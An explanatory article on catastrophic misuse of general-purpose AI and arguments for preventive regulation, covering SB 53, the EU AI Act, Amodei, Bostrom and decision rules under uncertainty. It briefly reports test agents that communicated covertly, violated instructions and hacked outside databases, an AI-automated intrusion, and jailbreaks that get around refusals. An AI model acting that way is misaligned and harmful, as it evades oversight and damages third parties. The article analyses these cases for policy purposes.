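# Catastrophic misuse of general-purpose AI and the case for preventive regulation

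## What catastrophic misuse is, and what it means to regulate before harm occurs

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, unlike a model built for a single use such as reading X-rays. People use these models to write software, summarise research and plan laboratory work. Some of the same help would be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person or group to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale.

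No one has yet disclosed a catastrophic misuse of general-purpose AI. None of the incidents that leading AI companies have recently made public caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note on a draft federal law by the law firm Baker Botts. The European Union nonetheless has its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the developers of the most capable models. John Bailey compares the state laws in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and bills in Congress that would make audits and testing compulsory have yet to become law, according to *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey of the emerging American rules.

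These laws and bills are examples of preventive (ex ante) regulation, which imposes legal duties before harm occurs, such as testing, safeguards, audits or licences. Legislators must write them without knowing how likely the harm is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

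### General-purpose models and dual use

The legal definitions are close to the everyday one. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company sells or distributes it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, which is hard to write into a statute. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning.

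These models are dual-use because they are general, so the same capability can serve peaceful or harmful ends. For example, a technician growing a virus in a dish of cells might ask a model why the cells keep dying too early, and the model would list the likely causes and suggest what to check first. She may need the virus to make a vaccine, but someone who plans to release a virus also has to grow it and could ask exactly the same question. Unless the developer knows something about who is asking, it can't withhold the answer from the second person without also obstructing the vaccine work.

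According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money both to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines with AI and to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, too, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software helps whoever learns of the flaw first, whether that person means to repair it or exploit it.

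How much danger a model adds depends on what people could already do without it, not just on whether it can answer a dangerous question. Researchers use two terms for this, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than with the other resources available to them, such as a search engine or a textbook. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and information. A new model might give a novice substantial uplift over a textbook but add little marginal risk, because last year's models are still available and would have helped almost as much.

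### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. An accident is harm that nobody intends, as when a laboratory follows a faulty protocol that a model wrote and a pathogen escapes. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting outside its operators' control, also without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats "malicious use" as one category and groups reliability failures and loss of control in another, "malfunctions". It also uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

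Different kinds of AI incident need very different remedies. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist from getting help, but it doesn't stop a model from breaking out of a test environment. For that, the developer needs to contain the model and monitor it closely. An incident of one kind is therefore weak evidence for a rule aimed at another, but people who argue about AI policy often cite incidents without saying which kind they are.

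Two intrusions show what counts as misuse. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in a break-in, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. That was misuse, because people directed the operation and meant it to succeed. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, recounts that the agents communicated covertly through message boards, violated their instructions and hacked into outside databases. This was not misuse, because no human user set out to break into Hugging Face. The essay argues, fairly, that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition, but the classification does not depend on that.

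The Hugging Face case bears indirectly on misuse. It is evidence that AI agents can carry out a real intrusion, an ability a criminal might want to use. It doesn't show whether a criminal could have got the same help from a commercial product with the developer's protections switched on. Anyone who cites the case as a near miss for catastrophic misuse is assuming that those protections would also have failed, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

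### The routes to catastrophe

Lawmakers and developers focus on similar catastrophic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, included in the *AI Act Documents*, is a set of commitments for developers of the most capable models. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks, including those on critical systems; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. SB 53 covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and some serious crimes that a model might commit unsupervised, but not manipulation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets its internal safety levels partly by what a model can do in the four CBRN fields. The common ground on misuse is therefore CBRN weapons and cyberattacks on critical systems.

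Within that common ground, biology and cyber get most of the attention. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpts a warning in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called biology by far his greatest worry because its potential for destruction is so large and defence is so difficult. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his explanation that defence is difficult because a pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people at speed. The other weapons in the list do not spread on their own. A chemical agent harms the people it reaches and then disperses, so a bigger attack needs a bigger stock. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which governments guard and advice cannot replace.

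Cyberattacks draw attention because they consist of code and commands, which a model can write and, with the right tools, run. A would-be bioterrorist can get only advice from a model and must still do the laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents that criminal groups and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose models in their operations, but describes it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in the end. The draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress reflects the same priorities. According to Baker Botts, it would let a court halt a model only for a danger that comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer on the list.

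### Where the law draws the line

SB 53 has a number. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
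- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Oddly, the definition covers help with a weapon however closely a human directs the model, but covers a cyberattack only if the model works without meaningful human supervision. If a gang used a frontier model as an assistant, approved each step, and did $2 billion of damage to a hospital network, the attack would fall outside the definition on a plain reading, although most people would call it catastrophic misuse. The 2025 break-in, in which humans made only the critical decisions, would be a borderline case, and lawyers could dispute whether it qualifies.

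SB 53 also contains a rough test of marginal risk. The test excludes information that a model gives out if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that a library book contains similar information, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot provides it.

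The EU defines "systemic risk" without a casualty or damage figure. Under the EU AI Act, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact may come from a model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has these advanced capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Code of Practice lists features that make a risk more likely to qualify, including harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse and harm that a small number of people can trigger.

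A developer in California can at least tell how large a disaster it must plan for, but the threshold is rather arbitrary, and low compared with what people fear most. A chemical release in one crowded station could injure more than 50 people, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions. The European definition covers both, along with harms that few people would call catastrophic, such as widespread damage to fundamental rights. Two people who agree that the law should prevent "catastrophic" harm may therefore have very different events in mind.

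### Instruments before and after an attack

Suppose a man with a biology degree and a grievance releases a pathogen in a large city. The law could have intervened at many points.

Two years earlier, a company trains the model he will use. A licensing law could require the company to get permission first. A testing law could require it to let outsiders examine what the model can do before release. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys such systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, borrows from the rules for nuclear materials. Government agencies would define levels of hazard, and independent examiners would verify that each model has the protections for its level.

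When the company releases its model, it adds safeguards, which are measures to limit misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. These may stop the man when he opens an account six months before the attack and starts asking questions. They matter much less if he chooses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because he can remove the refusals and work where no company sees him. He may still have to buy genetic material. Nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is, could then catch him whatever model he used.

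After the release, doctors notice unusual cases, health authorities trace the outbreak, and hospitals treat the sick. How well this goes depends on resilience, society's capacity to block, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attacker has. Resilience matters mostly after the attack, but governments have to pay for disease surveillance and antiviral drugs years before. Police look for the attacker, and prosecutors charge him if he is alive. Survivors sue the company under liability law, which creates a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. Liability is the main ex post instrument. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that any one of these barriers would be enough, and Hindustan Times reports that they recommend layers of protection, from restricted access through screening and detection to deterrence and response.

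Liability applies only after harm occurs, but it can change what a company does beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. If a filter costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the expected saving is 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million a year, so the filter is worth buying even if no regulator demands it. The company has less reason to buy the filter if it doubts that a court would hold it responsible for what a criminal did, or if the damages would exceed everything it owns. A company that can't pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and liability deters it too little.

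Criminal law is also meant to deter harm in advance, and many countries punish making a biological weapon whether or not anyone uses it. But in the passage Axios excerpted, Amodei worries about disturbed individuals whose behaviour is unpredictable and irrational, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to die in his own attack. Developers do respond to costs and penalties, which is a large part of why the dispute is about what the law should require of them, even though they do not intend the harm.

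Supporters of preventive rules would require developers to test and safeguard dangerous models before anyone is hurt. Many appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat.

Supporters of liability first would leave the choice of precautions to developers and make them pay for the harm that results.

Supporters of putting resilience first would focus on defences that work against any attacker, whether or not the attacker uses AI, and would place few restrictions on the models.

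## The argument for preventive rules on AI developers

People who want preventive rules disagree about how strict the rules should be, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Some people want to cause death or destruction on a mass scale.
2. Lack of skill has stopped most of them.
3. Capable general-purpose models may supply the skill.
4. The harm could be too great to repair or compensate.
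5. The developer of a model is in a position to prevent its misuse, and prevention is much harder after release.
6. So the law should impose duties on developers before they release such models.

The conclusion requires one more premise, that the duties would prevent enough harm to justify the burdens they impose. A rule that kept useful models from vaccine researchers and stopped hardly any attackers would not meet this condition, even if premises 1 to 5 were all true. The amount of harm the duties would prevent depends partly on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows.

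### Ability and motive

Amodei makes the best-known recent case for the claims about attackers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay that Axios excerpted. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Someone who could make and release a plague is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive and be able to carry out a school shooting, but he can't make a virus. Amodei suspects that people with more ability tend to have less motive. He knows of exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs, but he thinks they become famous because they are so unusual.

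A sufficiently capable model would break the correlation by giving the loner the ability he lacks. Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about one that guides a person of average ability through the whole process over weeks or months and helps him fix what goes wrong. He compares this to technical support talking a customer through a computer problem. He also expects models to make some experts capable of larger attacks than they could manage alone.

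Some evidence suggests that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's negative correlation between ability and motive. He replies that if an attack takes high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, even if most people who would like to try do not. That is correct, but it also means that the record of successful attackers can't confirm his correlation. School shootings are better evidence for it, because they require little skill and people with little skill do commit them.

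Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had already published a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

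Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs fissile material, which is very hard to produce. The physicists who discovered the chain reaction did nothing to create that difficulty, so Bostrom concludes that we were lucky. If making a bomb had been easy, he thinks, hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion.

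Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far higher than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53.

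Bostrom also explains why a weapon doesn't have to be very easy to make to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could, with the same effort, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. He also sees little hope in reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives. He guesses that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, since a new technology might be so destructive that a handful of users, or even one, would be enough.

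Bostrom writes about technology in general and does not propose rules for AI developers. He examines remedies such as intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, along with narrower steps such as background checks for laboratory staff. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether surveillance on that scale would be worth its dangers, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Hanson (2018), responding to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards anything like easy nuclear weapons and warns against relying too much on governance.

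### A worked example

Both versions of the argument rest on a simple piece of probability. Let *N* be the number of people able to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and *p* the chance that any one of them attempts it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a capable person attempts a catastrophic attack in a given year, is one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 30,000 people are capable, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3% a year. If AI raises the number of capable people to 3 million and *p* stays the same, the chance rises to about 95%.

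When *p* is this small, the yearly chance of at least one attempt depends almost entirely on *N* × *p*, the expected number of attempts a year, which rises from 0.03 to 3. A mistake about motive therefore matters as much as a change in ability. If the true *p* were one in 100 million, the yearly chance with 3 million capable people would again be about 3%.

There is very little evidence about *p*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. This share of the population can be converted to a yearly rate. If one person in a million would make a single attempt at some point in 40 years of adult life, *p* is one in 40 million. With 3 million capable people, the yearly chance is then about 7%.

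Trained biologists provide a rough check. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Twenty years at that rate would produce about 200,000 graduates. If all of them were capable and *p* were one in a million, they would make an attempt about once every five years. That looks too high, even allowing for undiscovered plots. Either biologists are less inclined to mass murder than this value of *p* implies, or most of them lack the particular skills needed.

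The example also assumes that the 3 million have the same motives as the original 30,000. If Amodei is right about the correlation, the newcomers would on average be more dangerous than the experts, and biologists' good record would be weak evidence about them. But most of the newcomers would be ordinary people with access to a good model, and some would lose interest long before they had a weapon.

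It is also doubtful that attempts are independent. Amodei himself points out that murderers copy one another: serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain it. Copying would bunch attempts together. Suppose that nobody is interested in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth the idea catches on and *p* rises to ten in a million. With 3 million capable people, the long-run average is still three attempts a year, but the chance of any attempt in a given year falls from 95% to 10%. There would be about 30 attempts in the bad year, which health services would find much harder to handle than 30 spread over a decade.

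Finally, attempts can fail, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's did when it tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, three attempts a year give about a 14% yearly chance of at least one success. AI could raise that chance by increasing the number of people who can make a serious attempt and by making each attempt more likely to succeed. Even a successful release might kill a few people rather than millions.

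The formula shows that a society can become much more dangerous without any change in how many people wish it harm. The size of the danger depends on a number that nobody has measured, so the 95% is not a forecast.

### Why developers, and why before release

The argument so far does not single out AI developers. The regulatory half of it goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some worked for firms they proposed to regulate. Many proposals at the time would have regulated AI by use, with special rules for settings such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The paper argued that this would miss some of the worst dangers, because a general-purpose model reaches users whom nobody can identify in advance, and criminals do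 not comply with regulators as hospitals and banks do. It gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to control after release.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" describes an "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear rather suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as the paper acknowledges, but its argument does not depend on them, because nobody can test a model on every task it might perform, and users keep finding ways to get more out of models already on sale. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and further training on specialised data or access to tools such as a search engine can do the same. A developer might therefore release a dangerous model after testing it honestly and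 finding nothing alarming.

Even if the developer knows about the danger and trains the model to refuse harmful requests, users find ways around the refusals, which the paper calls the deployment safety problem. One way is to use "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. Attackers can keep trying new prompts for as long as the model is available. Stricter refusals would obstruct more legitimate work because the models are dual-use.

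The proliferation problem concerns the spread of models beyond their developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. A model can spread because its developer publishes it, a rival reproduces it, or somebody steals it. When Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the trained parameters on several websites within a week. Rivals commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one or two years.

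These problems make one another worse. If a developer publishes a model and someone discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the developer can't recall the copies. This is the main reason for acting before release, and in some cases before training is complete, since someone could steal a model before it is released. Because they were concerned about irreversible harm, the authors wanted regulation to cover only models that could cause harm so serious that remedies afterward would be insufficient.

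Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments help develop safety standards, require developers to register and report what they are doing, and then make sure that developers comply. Under the standards, a developer would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, match the conditions of release to the risk, and repeat the assessment as new information came in. A model that could help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might go on sale with identity checks and close monitoring, while a model able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be sold.

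To enforce the standards, a regulator could fine companies or withdraw their permission to operate. The strictest option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one. The paper compared the release licence to the approval of new medicines. It did not recommend licences for the models of 2023, which it described as not yet posing severe risks. It warned that premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that licensing could concentrate power in the few companies that held licences. It suggested a threshold of 10^26 computing operations as one simple test of which models to cover, and the same figure now appears in SB 53.

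Some developers take these precautions voluntarily, but they cost money. Amodei writes that Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and that for some of its models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. A rival could save money by removing its own classifiers, while the public would bear most of the added risk. Amodei concludes that voluntary action by one company can't solve the problem.

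Amodei nonetheless asks for less than the 2023 paper considered. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies, which are fairly modest, than for its warnings. Amodei would begin with laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, then add narrow requirements as the evidence of danger improves. He thinks the time for such requirements may be close for biological weapons. His company already pays for these safeguards, so he would gain if the law made his competitors pay for them too. That is a reason to check his claims about risk against other evidence, though it doesn't make the point about incentives wrong.

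### Objections to the premises

Very few violent people seem to want mass death. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Those who do turn to violence may have good reasons to avoid biological weapons. Amodei calls this the best objection to his argument and lists several of the reasons. A pathogen may well infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at chosen victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many killers. Producing one also takes months of careful laboratory work, and most disturbed people lack the patience for that.

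Amodei replies that motives can change, and that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have put great time and effort into their attacks. He adds that even a very rare motive has to appear only once. The hijackers are a good answer to the point about patience. But the "only once" point concerns how bad a single attack might be, not how likely it is, and in the worked example a sufficiently rare motive cancelled out the whole effect of AI on ability. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He fears the risk added up over several years and millions of people, and someone who thinks the motive is a hundred times rarer than he does could accept all his reasoning and worry far less.

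Other critics accept that the motive exists but doubt that a lack of information stops attackers. They used to argue that everything a terrorist could learn from a model was already on Google. Amodei answers that genomes are freely available online but that certain key steps and much of the practical know-how are not. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between asking one question and getting a synthesised answer, and having to search for the pieces and probably failing.

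Expertise still matters. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and understood little of the results. A chatbot could have explained the terms, but the reporter thought that turning the explanations into anything useful would be exhausting. That barrier may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that within a few years people will ask AI agents such questions, and the agents will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

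An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to release the weapon, and a model can't provide a laboratory. Materials may be less of an obstacle than the critics suppose. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He also reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This is a company's estimate about its own field, and a very small chance is still small when doubled. The premise that models "may supply the skill" is plausible on this evidence, but determining how much skill they supply will require much better measurement.

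The developer's connection to the crime is also indirect. After a model is released, a stranger must decide to kill, work for months and make several purchases before anyone dies. The law does not usually require a licence to publish a microbiology textbook, and critics can reasonably ask why it should not concentrate on the killer or on the company that sells him DNA.

One argument for regulating AI developers is that an attacker may not care about punishment, and a DNA seller sees an order but not the conversation that led to it. A developer that runs its own model can see that conversation and refuse to continue it. There are also few frontier developers and many possible attackers. Amodei also supports compulsory screening of DNA orders, but as an addition to safeguards on models rather than a replacement.

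Governments sometimes regulate people who have no part in any crime. In the United States, most people who possess certain highly dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government and accept security checks and inspections, even if they have harmed nobody. Anderljung and colleagues used this as a precedent for licensing AI development. The comparison helps rebut the claim that such duties are unprecedented, but it is a weaker guide to how strict they should be, because few people need a dangerous pathogen, while millions have harmless uses for a general-purpose model.

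The reply also depends on there being few developers. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if millions of people could afford to create a frontier model, governments might do better to regulate how people use such models and protect society against dangerous uses. Their examples of rapid spread suggest that rules on the leading developers would delay access to a dangerous capability rather than prevent it permanently. A delay can still be valuable. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it, but this works only if someone uses the extra time to build the protection.

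## Why an uncertain risk is taken as a reason to act

In the worked example above, with 3 million capable people, the yearly chance of an attempted attack was 95% or 3%, depending on a guess about motive. A lawmaker has to vote on the bill despite this uncertainty. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for making such decisions, and the rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same facts.

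### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the probabilities. A casino knows the odds at roulette exactly, and a motor insurer can predict next year's crashes fairly well by counting last year's. Under uncertainty, people can describe what might happen but have no sound way to estimate how likely it is.

Catastrophic misuse of AI is an uncertain risk because there is no record from which to estimate how often it happens. No cases are known so far, but a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose capable models have been on sale for three years without a catastrophe. Even if the yearly chance had been 63%, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance of that happening. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and ruling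 out 1 in 300 would take about 900.

Conditions would not stay the same for that long. Developers release new models every few months, safeguards change, and attackers learn from one another. The longer record of terrorism before AI doesn't help much either, since the dispute is about whether AI will change the rate.

Some philosophers and statisticians reject Knight's distinction because they take a probability to be just a degree of belief, revealed by the bets a person would accept. That may be right for one person making her own decisions, but a government may have advisers whose honest estimates differ by a factor of 100, and no track record by which to judge whom to trust.

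### Expected value

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires developers to test their models before release. The law would cost $1 billion a year and cut by 30% the yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, which is close to the figures American agencies use, $1 trillion equals 100,000 deaths. The legislature's advisers estimate that, without the law, the yearly chance of such an attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. All these figures are invented to show how decision rules work.

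The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If *p* is the yearly chance of the attack, the law prevents an expected loss of

0.3 × *p* × $1 trillion = *p* × $300 billion

a year. This equals the law's cost when *p* is 1 in 300. At 1 in 100 the law prevents $3 billion of expected damage for its $1 billion. At 1 in 10,000 it prevents only $30 million, and the other $970 million is wasted.

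The advisers' estimates lie on both sides of the break-even point, so whether the law passes depends on how the legislature averages them. It could reasonably represent its ignorance in either of two ways. If it gives equal weight to the highest and lowest estimates, the average is about 1 in 200 and the law passes. If it instead spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, it treats the true figure as equally likely to lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 465, and the law fails.

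High estimates strongly affect any such average. The law passes if the most worried adviser gets about a third of the weight, even if the least worried gets the rest. A legislator can therefore think the danger is probably negligible and still have good reason to vote for the law.

Most people consider a ruinous loss worse than its dollar value suggests. They pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fires, because losing a house would upend their lives. Expected value in dollars leaves this out, because it counts a $1 trillion loss as exactly a thousand times as bad as a $1 billion loss. If a society would suffer as much from a single $1 trillion disaster as from $3 trillion of scattered losses, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 900.

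### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't use probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them.

Under a strict maximin rule, the country should not adopt this safety law. Without the law, the worst outcome is a $1 trillion attack. With the law, the worst outcome is the same attack after the country has also spent $1 billion. The law makes the attack less likely but not impossible, and maximin compares only worst outcomes, so the lower probability makes no difference. Only a measure that removed the danger altogether or made the attack less damaging could satisfy maximin.

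The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a variant in 1989 that applies the caution to the probabilities instead. The legislature would judge each option by the most pessimistic estimate it considers credible. If that estimate is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion a year without the law and $8 billion with it, including the law's cost, so the law passes. But the result now depends entirely on whose estimates the legislature considers credible, so a single alarmed adviser can decide the vote.

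The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to establish when maximin is reasonable in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee them;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

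Gardiner added that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic, so that nobody can win an argument by imagining something horrible.

For a dual-use technology, Gardiner's conditions give little support to either the testing law or a complete halt to frontier AI. The testing law does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because the attack could still happen. A halt would come closer to guaranteeing one, but people would lose medicines and other benefits that they care about a great deal, so the condition about gains would not be met.

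### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Its most influential statement is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

This is a weak form of the principle, because it removes only one excuse for inaction. An opponent of the testing law could no longer object merely that the danger is unproven, but could still argue that the law costs too much or that something else would achieve the same for less. If screening DNA orders gave the same 30% cut for $200 million, the testing law would not be cost-effective. Some developers already follow a private version of the weak form when they add protections because they "cannot rule out" that a model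 is dangerous.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, but he accepts its weak forms. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls it quite sensible not to rule out regulation for lack of decisive evidence.

The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to do the risky thing. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, an activity "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. On this view, the testing law is far too lenient because it leaves 70% of the danger in place. A developer would have to prove its model safe before releasing it, and the calculation about quiet years suggests that this would be difficult.

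Many versions lie between these two. The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted them into four in 2002:

- Non-preclusion: uncertainty does not automatically rule out regulation.
- Margin of safety: regulators keep an activity well below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
- Best available technology: operators must use the best protections available unless they show that there is no appreciable risk.
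- Prohibition: operators may not proceed at all unless they show this.

A law requiring developers to use the best safeguards they have would be a best-available-technology rule. People who endorse "the precautionary principle" for AI may therefore want anything from permission to regulate to a ban.

### Sunstein's exception for catastrophes

Sunstein rejects strong precaution as a general rule but makes an exception for catastrophes. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) sets out an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for cases in which the worst outcome would be catastrophic and regulators can't assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should compare the worst outcomes of their options. If one option has a much less terrible worst outcome and is not extraordinarily burdensome, they should choose it and use the cheapest effective means.

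*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for taking precautions against catastrophic risks. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. The second is that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of acting come now and the benefits much later. Both are compatible with relying on expected value alone, because they concern people who miscalculate it or ignore the result. Only the third, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, offers a reason to go beyond expected value.

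The testing law would probably qualify under Sunstein's principle. A loss equivalent to 100,000 deaths is a catastrophe, the advisers can't agree within a factor of 100, and $1 billion a year is not an extraordinary burden for a rich country. A legislator whose best guess was 1 in 1,000 might therefore support the law, even though she would vote against it on expected value. Sunstein had in mind measures that eliminate the worst outcome, though, while this law only makes it less likely. It is also unclear when a burden becomes extraordinary, so two legislators could both accept the principle and disagree about a law that cost $50 billion.

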